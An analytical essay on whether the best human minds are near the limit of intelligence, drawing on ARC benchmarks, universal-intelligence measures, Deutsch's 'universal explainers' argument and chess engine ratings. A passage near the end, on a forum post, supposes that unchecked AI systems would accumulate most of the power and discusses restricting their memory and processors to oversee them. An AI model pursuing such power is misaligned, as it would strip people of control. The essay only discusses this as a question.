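The games are also a narrow sample of what people learn. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure talent for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. These are good reasons not to call Astra generally intelligent because of its score, and they are equally good reasons not to treat the earlier human lead on ARC as evidence that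 people are near the limit.

Testing Chollet's claim directly would require calculating his ratio for a person and comparing it with the highest possible value. Nobody has done this. The formula depends on the length of the shortest program that solves each task, and no computer can calculate that length in general.

### Can tools replace memory?

ARC Prize tested Astra in two set-ups, and the comparison is relevant to what Chollet says about tools. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, much like a person with a notebook. In the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. At the same effort setting, it scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% when it also kept its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

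So for these models a notebook was a poor substitute for memory. People have more practice with notes and may use them better. Still, the experiment shows how hard it is to separate learning efficiency from memory, since better memory alone made the same model look like a much more efficient learner.

Towell argues that notes might not be enough, because a person can write down 500 variables but can only think about a few at a time, so they could miss a pattern that involves hundreds of them. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how all its parts affect each other, and biologists had spent decades trying to predict these shapes with supercomputers before AlphaFold largely solved the problem.

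Smith suggests that some phenomena follow "cloud laws", patterns that technology can use but that are too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another. Human language may be an example, since AI systems learned to produce it even though linguists never managed to write down all its rules. Adding more scientists would not help much with such a pattern if each has to simplify it before passing it on.

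Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built and now use. That is true, but if AI counts as a tool, the claim that people with tools can match AI becomes trivial. The claim also gives us no reason to worry less about an AI that acts without people.

### Round for which problems?

Chollet ties his measure to the tasks that people care about. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid any such choice with a measure they call universal intelligence, which scores an agent on every environment that a computer could simulate:

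Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all environments.

The upper bound on this measure is the score of a theoretical agent called AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. AIXI weighs every environment that fits its experience, considers everything that could happen next, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff induction, it is impossible to compute. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces a rough version of the test and tries it on simple learning programs, but nobody has scored a person on the measure.

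An agent could score close to the maximum and still be bad at difficult tasks. If there were just three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in each of the simpler two and nothing in the third would score 0.675. Perfect performance in the third would raise its score only to 0.676. Chess takes far more than 10 bits to describe, and politics more still, so an agent could be hopeless at both and lose almost none of its score.

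The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this as a basis for measuring intelligence. But any measure needs some weights, and equal weights would rate every method as equally intelligent. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, show that all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s starts 1, 1, 1 and every continuation is equally likely. Predicting 1 next will be right half the time, but so will predicting 0. To do better than chance, a learner has to assume that some patterns are more likely than others, and it will do worse wherever that assumption is wrong.

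How round the ball is therefore depends on which problems are considered. In 2019 Chollet used the theorem to argue that human intelligence is specialised. He wrote that people are excellent at finding their way and packing shapes in two dimensions, noticeably worse in three, and practically helpless in four. Towell uses this against Chollet's newer claim, arguing that the ball is round for the kinds of problems evolution tested people on and flat for the rest.

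The theorem doesn't prove that people are far from the bound, because our world has regularities, and a mind could be close to perfect for the problems that come up in it. But anyone who claims that human minds are close to perfect in this sense has to specify the problems, and many modern ones, such as designing a computer chip, never came up while our brains were evolving.

Smith had suggested a narrower version of Chollet's claim a year earlier, that people may be near the maximum in a few abilities, such as finding patterns in very little data and forming judgements from them. This would explain why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would probably sound like any other bright person when recommending a place for lunch. The narrower claim is more plausible than a general ceiling, and it leaves room for machines to be far ahead at everything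 else.

### Would the last improvements be small?

Whether improvements near the bound look "marginal", as Chollet calls them, depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares two measures of the same system. The percentage of answers it gets right can't go above 100%, but the average time it works before making a mistake has no upper limit.

Suppose that a project takes 1,000 steps and that a single mistake ruins it. Someone who gets 99% of steps right will finish with probability

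0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004%

Someone who gets 99.9% right will finish with probability

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

The difference per step is less than one percentage point, but the second worker finishes more than a third of such projects and the first almost never finishes one. Real projects tolerate more errors, since people check their work and correct mistakes. Competition can also turn a small advantage into a large difference in outcome. Hutter observes that split seconds decide races, and that a tiny advantage in intelligence might likewise decide which of two agents survives.

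### Which ceiling?

The idea of a ceiling on intelligence is older than Chollet's posts. In his 2016 essay *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave several reasons to doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself without end. One was that intelligence may have fundamental limits, as physics does with the speed of light. Another was that intelligence takes more than speed, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, replied in 2017 that a limit could exist and still be far above the human level. This reply to the argument from physics seems right, since the speed of light is a real limit but is about 24 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter.

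Hutter had reached a similar position in 2012. His theory implies a maximum level of intelligence, and he considers the possibility that people are already close to it. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either", he writes. He sees no good argument that people are near the top even among possible biological minds, let alone among all possible minds.

Ord's paper distinguishes several ceilings that self-improving AI might hit. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and could lose a game in which it started too far behind. Below that is the most intelligence that the available matter and energy can support. A galaxy has more of both than one solar system, but its resources would take a very long time to reach. AI could also stall earlier because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available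 training data, or because the first system to try improving itself was too flawed to make much progress.

These ceilings support different conclusions. If AI stopped improving because it ran out of training data, for instance, that would not be evidence that people had been near the limit of intelligence. Nor would it mean that AI had stopped at the human level. None of Ord's ceilings depends on how intelligent people are, so without some further argument, it would be a coincidence if one of them fell just above Einstein's level.

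### The physical limits of computation

Physics limits how much any machine can compute. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs between 10^15 and 10^16 calculations a second. The supercomputer Frontier performs about 10^18, which is 100 to 1,000 times as many, but it uses roughly a million times the brain's 20 watts. By this rough comparison, the brain performs 1,000 to 10,000 times as many calculations per unit of energy.

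The brain may not be very far from the physical limit on efficiency. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature. If each of the brain's calculations takes 10,000 erasures, which is only a guess, a perfect machine with the same power supply could do about 7 × 10^17 calculations a second, or 70 to 700 times the estimate for the brain.

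Landauer's limit would allow a computer with the Frontier supercomputer's power supply to perform at least 70 million times as many calculations a second as the brain does. The limit is lower at colder temperatures, and a computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle get around it.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, more than 10^34 times the estimate for a brain. Nobody expects to build a computer that reaches this limit, because it would have to convert its entire mass into energy and would resemble a nuclear explosion.

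None of these limits is close enough to the brain to support the ceiling claim, but they are limits on computation rather than intelligence. Extra computation helps only if the machine has a method that can use it. Hutter notes that some search and planning methods keep improving until they find the best answer, whereas many learning methods stop improving before they reach it, no matter how long they run.

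## Can people understand anything that any mind can?

The physicist David Deutsch, whose 1985 paper helped found quantum computing, argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can. He does not argue, as Chollet does, that people learn with nearly perfect efficiency. An AI or an alien might think faster or remember more, but on his view it would not differ from us in kind.

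Deutsch made the case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes the reply. Deutsch argues that if our brains are only too slow or forgetful, computers can compensate, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He cites a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If no amount of speed or memory would be enough, Deutsch thinks Rees is saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers little better than believing in the supernatural.

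Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives a shorter version based on computer science. Written out, it looks like this:

1. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
2. All thinking, including understanding, is computation.
3. So a person can understand anything that any mind can.

### Carrying out any computation

The claim about pencil and paper is solid. In 1936, Alan Turing based his definition of computation on a human clerk who looks at a symbol, follows a rule about what to write and where to look next, and repeats. He proved that a single machine working this way can imitate any other such machine, if it has a description of the other machine's rules.

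The individual steps can be so simple that a patient child could do every one by hand. A rule called NAND takes two digits that are each 0 or 1. It gives 0 if both are 1, and otherwise gives 1. Putting the same digit in both places flips it, since 1 NAND 1 is 0 and 0 NAND 0 is 1. Flipping the result of a NAND gives AND, which is 1 only when both digits are 1. An engineer can combine enough NANDs to make a circuit that adds, and then, with some memory, a whole computer.

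Neither people nor computers have the unlimited memory that a universal machine strictly needs, but both can add more as they need it, so this is a weak objection to treating them as universal.

A more serious problem is that many things are universal in this sense. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough grid can carry out any computation, but nobody thinks it could understand physics. Deutsch agrees that hardware doesn't set people apart. In Patel's 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, he guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired its neurons in enough detail. He thinks people are special because their mental "software" can create new explanations. So the ability to carry out any computation can't be what lets people understand everything, because by his own account an ape's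 brain has the hardware for it too.

### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* describes a thought experiment that shows how someone can follow a computation without understanding it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching one group of symbols to another. He knows no Chinese, and the symbols look to him like "meaningless squiggles". But the rules are so good that the answers he passes out of the room look like those of a native speaker.

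Searle wanted to show that a computer can't understand anything just by running a program. The best-known objection is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists this as the systems reply.

Deutsch's argument has a problem whether Searle or the systems reply is right. If Searle is right, understanding is more than computation. If the systems reply is right, the system as a whole understands Chinese, but the man in the room still doesn't. Similarly, if the rules were the program of a superintelligence working on physics, the man could carry out every step without understanding the symbols he wrote down.

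One participant in the forum discussion points out that when Einstein worked with a pencil, the important results went back into his head, and he could reason further with them. The same participant says that he could have learned the basic operations of logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea why he was doing them or how they related to anything else.

Deutsch could answer that by "understanding" he means explanatory knowledge, not the ability to follow rules. He also expects people to speed up their own thinking with the same technology that speeds up machines, so someone who added enough hardware to their brain might understand what the superintelligence had discovered. But if changes to the brain count, the ape can understand quantum theory too, once somebody has rewired its brain. Deutsch would say that the ape needs a new program, while a person needs only more speed and memory.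 That may be true, but Rees doubts it, and people's ability to follow rules does not settle the question.

### The cost of thinking by hand

The Foresight Institute, which promotes research on future technologies, applies the Chinese Room to levels of intelligence. It suggests that the level needed to work through an AI's program on paper is, in a sense, equal to every other level. But it estimates that the room would run about a quadrillion (10^15) times too slowly.

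That is also the low end of the estimates Hutter cites for the brain's calculations per second. Someone who did one calculation a second, without sleeping, would need

10^15 seconds ÷ (3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year) ≈ 32 million years

to work through a single second of thought. A minute of thought would take 1.9 billion years, and an hour would take about eight times the present age of the universe. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work and never had to wait for each other, one second of thought would still take them about 35 hours.

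The Foresight Institute also uses this slowness to argue that a mind's program can only become so efficient. If programmers could improve its efficiency without limit, the man in the room could eventually run a superintelligence in real time by shuffling cards, which is clearly impossible. This is a good argument that some limit exists, but it gives no reason to think people are near it.

Deutsch accepts that speed matters. He told Patel that some travelling salesman problems would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that people can use any faster computer that gets built. Patel doubted that people can expand the brain's own speed and memory so easily, and I think he was right to, since having a fast computer doesn't make a person think faster.

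Its owner still has to take in the results at human reading speed.

The same difficulty weakens the choice that Deutsch offered Rees, because an explanation can be natural and still be too long for anybody to hold in mind. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek worked out how far whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a² + b² = c². They proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof filled 200 terabytes. At 50 bits per second, the top of the range that Zheng and Meister give for reading and recognising objects, a person would need about a million years to read it.

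Deutsch could say that a huge list of cases is not an explanation, and that somebody may yet find a short reason why the limit is 7,824. Perhaps somebody will, but some important facts may have no short explanation.

### Are all people universal explainers?

Patel asked Deutsch about the 21–24% of American adults who scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, many of whom could not add up a bank deposit slip. If everybody is a universal explainer, these people should be able to learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, and that with so many people the cause of the low scores is "definitely" software. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it.

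Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that genes matter a great deal. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere. He suggested that IQ might depend on how parents treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that parents might unconsciously respond to some trait that twins share.

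Deutsch has a point about the survey, since about a quarter of the lowest group were immigrants, some of whom were still learning English. His explanation of the twins is much less convincing because it needs an unknown trait that leads different parents to treat separated twins alike. Genes that affect the brain would explain the same result more simply. Even if the cause is software, two universal explainers could still differ greatly, if one person's software lets them invent quantum computing and another's keeps them from ever learning it.

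### Are some truths closed to people?

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn think there are things people can never understand. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could eventually solve, from mysteries, which they never could. He gives the example of a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one where the correct turns follow the prime numbers. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. He thinks dogs are closed to electrons, and people are closed to how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks consciousness still has an ordinary scientific explanation, so Deutsch can't dismiss his view as an appeal to the supernatural.

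Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses having a true theory with feeling that one grasps it. McGinn's evidence is that the link between brain and mind seems baffling, but so does quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in two places at once, and physicists still use it to make accurate predictions. Geometry offers a simpler example. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a schoolchild can calculate that if its sides are 1 metre long, its longest diagonal is

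√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 metres

Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, argues that the limits of an unaided mind need not apply to a mind with help. Unlike Chomsky's rat, which can't write down a list of primes, people have instruments that detect what their senses can't, notation that records what they would forget, and colleagues who know things they don't.

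This is a good reply to McGinn, although Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that some things may still be closed to us. It is less helpful to Deutsch, because if people can have a correct theory that none of them really grasps, then having the theory is not the kind of understanding he promised. A mind that could picture four dimensions as easily as we picture three would presumably notice things that we would have to work out by slow calculation.

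McGinn himself comes close to the ceiling claim in *Limits of Intelligence*. He guesses that people are about nine tenths of the way to the highest possible intelligence, on the grounds that there is only so much to know about reality and we have already learned a lot of it. He compares reality to checkers, where he thinks there is nothing more to learn once you know the rules. But most people who know the rules of checkers play it badly. He also thinks there is only so much logic to know, which is wrong at least in mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could generate is enough to prove every truth about whole numbers, so mathematicians will never run out of things to discover.

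### Is universal learning the last difference in kind?

A related claim, debated at length on internet forums about AI, is that somewhere between honeybees and humans, minds gained the ability to learn anything learnable, and that no further jump of this sort is possible.

The idea comes from computer science. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't reliably check whether every opening bracket in a text has a closing one, because it loses count when too many brackets are nested. With unlimited paper, it could do this and everything else a Turing machine can, and nobody knows how to build a machine that can compute anything more. If chimpanzees are like the machine that loses count and people are like the Turing machine, a superintelligence could be faster than us but couldn't compute anything that we couldn't compute with enough time and paper.

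Critics reply that Turing proved a theorem about computing, but nobody has proved anything similar about learning. They also ask where the boundary lies. If someone with an IQ of 70 is not a universal learner, is someone with an IQ of 80, or 90? Defenders answer that a broken laptop doesn't show that computers aren't universal. This answer covers people with brain damage but not the ordinary differences between healthy people. Another critic suggests that, shortly before humans took over, a chimpanzee could have made the same argument by comparing itself with ants. Differences in kind are much easier to recognise afterwards, and early human speech might have seemed only slightly better than the calls of other apes.

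*How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post that its writer labels as speculation, proposes that language was a one-time jump. People might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, and language might account for most of what they have achieved since. If so, AI could produce geniuses but not "AI gods", because there would be no second jump. One reply is that language is valuable because it passes on knowledge, and machines can do this far better. A professor needs years to teach a student part of what she knows, while a company can copy a trained AI in full. The post's writer agrees that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power, but thinks they would be easier to oversee if their advantage came from speed and numbers, because people could restrict the systems' memory and processors.

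### What would universality establish?

If Deutsch is right, people could understand any discovery an AI made, given enough time and help. That would mean an AI could in principle explain its plans to us, though we might not understand the explanation in time to act on it.

Universality would not limit how far two minds can differ in speed, memory or success. In Deutsch's own account of prehistory, for example, our ancestors could already think creatively hundreds of thousands of years ago, but in a typical generation nobody invented anything because their cultures suppressed new ideas. On this account, they had the same kind of mind as modern physicists, who can build nuclear weapons. Similarly, a medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could have learned how it works, but that ability would not have protected his castle from an attacker who already had cannons.

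A machine can also succeed without understanding anything in Deutsch's sense. He writes that computer programs so far have no idea what they are doing or why, and that a chess program can't even choose to play a different game. Such a program can still win at chess. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would be convinced an AI was a general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. A system could fall short of that standard and still be better than people at many tasks that bring power.

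Deutsch writes that machines with minds like ours could be very dangerous, just as humans are, and that the way to avoid disaster is to give them full rights and bring them up as members of an open society.

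## How much room above the best humans is there in chess?

Chess is a good test of the claim that the best human minds are close to the limit, because people have studied it for centuries and its rating scale continues past the best human. Computers have shown that the top players of the 1920s were far from perfect play, though José Raúl Capablanca, world champion for most of that decade, thought the limit was near. He worried that masters had become so good that nearly every game between them would end in a draw, and he proposed a bigger board with extra pieces.

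### Human and engine ratings

Magnus Carlsen is still the highest-rated human. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), he stood at 2804 in December, his lowest rating since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any human has reached.

The best-known chess program, or engine, is Stockfish, which volunteers develop and anyone can download. In March 2026 Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list for engines, had Stockfish 18 at 3553 in fast games, 3627 in longer ones and 3665 in the longest. If the highest figure were on the same scale as Carlsen's rating, he would be 861 points behind, and his expected score per game would be

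1 / (1 + 10^(861/400)) ≈ 0.7%

The figures are not really on the same scale, though, because an Elo rating only compares a player with others in the same pool. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates people on their games against other people, while the engine lists rate programs on their games against other programs. Top players now rarely play serious games against engines on equal terms, so few results connect the two pools.

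Engine lists also differ from each other. In May, CCRL (2026), a volunteer-run list, rated the older Stockfish 17.1 at 3792, which is 146 to 268 points higher than the same version's rating on Computer Chess Index. Rebel (2021), a chess-programming site, found that the best engines had gained 585 points since 2006 on one list and 778 on another. Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish is between about 0.3% and 1.3%, depending on the list, so he would lose a match badly in either case.

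In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that Stockfish 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would be on par with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game. Computer Chess Index rates version 18 another 225 to 395 points above version 11. Seven seconds is less of a handicap than it seems, since Stockfish examines millions of positions a second. Chollet would count that speed as an advantage "besides intelligence", but it doesn't affect how far human play is from the best possible play.

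The gap above Carlsen is less than half of the human range, which AI Impacts put at about 2,000 points. Hofstadter was right, at least for chess, to want a wide gap between the champion and the weakest players.

### Where does chess end?

A perfect player would never turn a won position into a draw or a drawn position into a loss. Perfect play exists in theory because chess is finite. Researchers have worked it out in full for some simpler games, but chess has far too many positions for anyone to do the same.

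Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist known for detecting cheating in chess, found a way to estimate the ceiling without knowing the perfect moves. In his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he calls a player "top-class" if it can expect to score at least 25% against every possible opponent. He thinks Stockfish 17 may well be top-class if it has about two hours for a game and varies its moves a little at random. Without the variation, an opponent who knew exactly how the program would reply to every move could find one winning game and keep repeating it.

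The Elo formula then gives the ceiling. If a player scores a fraction E against an opponent, the opponent is stronger by

d = 400 × log₁₀((1 − E) / E)

For E = 0.25, the fraction inside the logarithm is 3, and d is about 191 points. Regan rounds this to 200 and concludes that nobody could be rated above the 3800s. Allowing for uncertainty, he takes 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

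The answer depends heavily on the 25%, which nobody can test without a perfect opponent. A player who never won would score 25% by drawing half the games and losing the rest. Here is what other scores would imply, taking Stockfish 17's rating as 3638, its highest on Computer Chess Index:

| Stockfish 17's score against the strongest possible opponent | Room above Stockfish 17 | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
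| 40% | 70 points | about 3710 |
| 25% | 191 points | about 3830 |
| 10% | 382 points | about 4020 |
| 1% | 798 points | about 4440 |

In the last case, Stockfish would be about as far below perfect play as Carlsen is below Stockfish.

The engines are still improving. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to another 44. If these gains add up, Stockfish 17 would score about 37% against Stockfish 19. That fits Regan's assumption, but it would mean that two years of work had used up nearly half the room he left for improvement. The gains look smaller against a wider field, with version 18 only 10 to 31 points above version 17 on Computer Chess Index.

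Regan also tried to find the ceiling by extrapolating from the moves that people play. As ratings rise, players more often choose the move the engine ranks first, and their average error shrinks. Extending the first trend to complete agreement with the engine gives a rating above 5000, while extending the second to zero error mostly gives between 3200 and 3500. He trusts neither figure, because strong engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, and the engine that judged the moves was running in a fast mode that plays at about 3100 to 3200. Its analysis is good enough to distinguish people from computers but not to reliably grade play stronger than its own.

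A cruder argument allows for a much higher ceiling. Suppose a player picks at random from three sensible moves each turn, one of which is always perfect. The chance of choosing perfectly for 40 moves in a row is (1/3)^40. If that earns a draw, the player's expected score against perfect play is at least half of this, about 4 × 10^−20, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 7,750 points. Carlsen is certainly better than this imaginary player, so perfect play would be rated below about 10,600, though the limit could be higher if games are longer. A firm upper limit is much harder to get than a plausible guess, and nobody thinks the true figure is anywhere near this one.

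### Draws between engines

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, ChessBase co-founder Friedel (2026) predicts that no player or program will ever pass an Elo rating of 4000. He thinks chess is a draw with good play, so a strong enough player can draw any game, however intelligent the opponent. He gives no calculation for 4000. One reader recalled estimating a ceiling of about 3800 by extrapolating from the draw rates of engines around 2010, which rose as the programs got stronger and had more time. The reader now thinks 3700 may be closer.

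In Fischer random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, some engines have already passed 4000. Banks (2026) lists 16 of them in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, led by Reckless at 4101. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on that list but 3829 on another list for a different shuffled variant. Friedel was talking about ordinary chess, so these ratings don't refute him, but they show that a ceiling of 4000 means little unless the rating list is specified.

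Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, but nobody has proved it. From ordinary openings and with plenty of time, the best engines draw almost all their games. Published draw rates are lower, partly because testers use fast games and unusual starting positions. In Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, a January 2026 version of Stockfish drew 69% of its fast games against each of its two nearest rivals. A tester who posts as Modern Times ran Stockfish 18 against a field of strong engines from shuffled starting positions, and it won 1,429 games, drew 1,910 and lost 61.

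Organisers of engine matches often choose openings that favour one side, to make draws less likely, and have the engines play each opening twice with colours reversed. In the 2020 final of a leading engine championship, Stockfish won 18 games, Leela Chess Zero won 9, and they drew the other 73, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *TCEC Season 19*. White won all 27 decisive games. In eight of the 50 pairs of games, each engine won with White, so those 16 wins probably owed more to the opening than to either engine.

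Draws also compress rating differences. Suppose two engines play 100 pairs of games, and the better one wins 30 pairs by 1½ to ½, loses 10 by the same score and ties 60. It wins three times as many pairs as it loses, but it scores only 110 out of 200, or 55%, which corresponds to a rating lead of just 35 points. Small rating gains at the top of an engine list can therefore hide a clear difference in skill.

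### Why perfect play has no fixed rating

A player who never makes mistakes can still be bad at getting opponents to make them. If chess is a draw with perfect play, most sensible first moves keep it a draw, and so do many silly ones. A perfect player who chose at random among the drawing moves would often drift into a slightly worse position and then hold it. Nobody could beat this player, but strong opponents could easily draw.

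Suppose this player draws every game with Stockfish 18 but wins 60% and draws 40% against Carlsen. Its estimated rating would be 3665 based on the games with Stockfish, the same as Stockfish's. Based on the games with Carlsen, where it scores 80%, the estimate would be 2804 + 241 = 3045. A second perfect player, who always picked the drawing move that was hardest to answer, might beat Carlsen nearly every time. The two perfect players would draw every game with each other and still have ratings hundreds of points apart.

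The player with the best results might not play perfectly. Against a weak opponent, a move that loses in theory can be the best practical choice if the opponent won't find the winning reply. Elo ratings can't represent this well because they use a single number for a player's strength against everyone. Regan's definition partly avoids the problem by covering every possible opponent, including one who has studied the engine's weaknesses.

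### Leela without a rook

In an odds game, the stronger side starts with less material. A side that starts a rook down is lost in theory and can win or draw only if the opponent makes mistakes. Odds games are useful for comparing people with engines because the result stays in doubt long after games with equal material have become hopeless for the person.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free engine whose neural network learned chess by playing against itself. It is usually a little weaker than Stockfish in normal games, but special versions are far better at giving odds. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* explains that the developers first used ordinary networks with a setting that allows for a weaker opponent. These networks played worse as the developers removed more pieces, especially bishops, which the network seemed to treat as still on the board. The developers then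 trained a network on games in which White was the stronger side. The aim is to reach a reasonable position from the opening and avoid forced exchanges, since exchanges make it easier for the side with extra material to win.

These programs are tuned to exploit human mistakes, and their training reportedly used networks that imitate human players. Leela would lose essentially every game to Stockfish if Stockfish had an extra rook.

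On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and were offered prize money for wins and draws. Leela ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. In most games it started without its queenside rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of those 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

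The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela's score of 71% was about what a player rated 2321 would get with all the pieces. Against players with master titles, the strongest of whom was rated 2463, it won nine games, drew five and lost three, a performance rating of 2417. It did worse against the weaker players partly because it allows early draws by repetition when it is far behind, and the weaker players were more willing to accept them. Many of the players were teenagers or in their early twenties, and young players are often better than their ratings.

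Leela's wins mostly came from complicated positions in which the person eventually overlooked something, often when short of time. The people who beat Leela simplified into endgames where their extra material decided the result. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Nobody won with less than 97% accuracy, and some players lost with 90–92%. Those losing scores seem close to perfect, much as the two workers in the earlier example with 1,000 steps seemed nearly equal.

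The Jerusalem games provide little evidence about other handicaps. Leela won both games it played without a knight, one of them against the top-rated player. Without both knights, it won one game, lost one and drew three, including one draw because its computer crashed. Leela had also played without a knight in an earlier match against the grandmaster Alex Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. It won 19 games, drew 3 and lost 2, although Lenderman reportedly started playing too fast after ten games.

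Leela does much better in blitz. Between February and late 2025 it gave rook odds to grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against opponents with an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909. Its performance rating at the same handicap was about 600 points lower in Jerusalem, where the players had more time to think.

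### A queen for a knight

In 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to beat one of them over 30 consecutive blitz games within 16 hours. The program started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86% in about the first 300 games against strong players, with three minutes a side. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

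At the slower speed, masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating over 2700, won the prize. He lost on his first day but went on to win by 20 points to 14. The runner-up, international master Felix Xie, scored 25 points to Leela's 32, and no other player came close to an even score. Leela often kept the position closed, so opponents had to give back material to make progress, and they took more than 70 moves on average to beat it. Leela used a network meant for rook odds because nobody had trained one for this handicap.

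Kaufman expects Leela to do worse the more time people have. In March he opened a second challenge, in which Leela starts without its two knights. A few days earlier, Kacper Drozdowski, an international master who had failed at the first challenge, convincingly beat Leela at these odds in test games with the extra second.

### How strong must a person be to break even?

The project's estimates for classical chess use FIDE ratings, while Kaufman's March 2025 estimates for blitz use Lichess ratings, so the two columns can't be compared.

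| Piece that Leela gives up | Classical, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Blitz, 5 minutes plus 3 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | no estimate | 2550 |
| Rook | about 2400 | 3050 |
| Knight | about 2600 | 3200 |

A FIDE rating of 2400 is typical of an international master, and 2600 of a strong grandmaster. Carlsen's blitz rating on Lichess was 3131 when Kaufman made his estimates, which implied that even Carlsen would be a slight underdog with an extra knight. Kaufman expected an international master with an extra queen to come out ahead, and a typical FIDE master, one title lower, to come out behind.

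The developers' rule of thumb is that each point of material changes performance by about 70 Elo points, counting a knight as 3 points, a rook as 4.6 and a queen as 9. The table suggests a figure nearer 100. In blitz, for example, the difference between a rook handicap and a queen handicap is 4.4 points of material and 500 rating points. Both figures are rough, because Leela's results also depend on how much time its human opponents have and how well it has trained for the handicap.

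Break-even levels have also risen quickly. Kaufman recalled that about ten years earlier, the best engine could barely give a knight to players rated around 2100 in classical chess. That level is now about 2600. In blitz, a knight was then about the right handicap against an ordinary grandmaster, and giving a queen would have seemed like a joke.

### Skill against material

Odds chess lets us measure a trade-off like the one Patel and Mukunda describe between intelligence and resources. Leela can start without a rook against an international master in a slow game and still score about half the points, so skill can make up for a considerable shortage of material. But a superhuman player still loses if it has too few pieces. One person who had played only about 15 normal games beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Even a perfect player can't win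 with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

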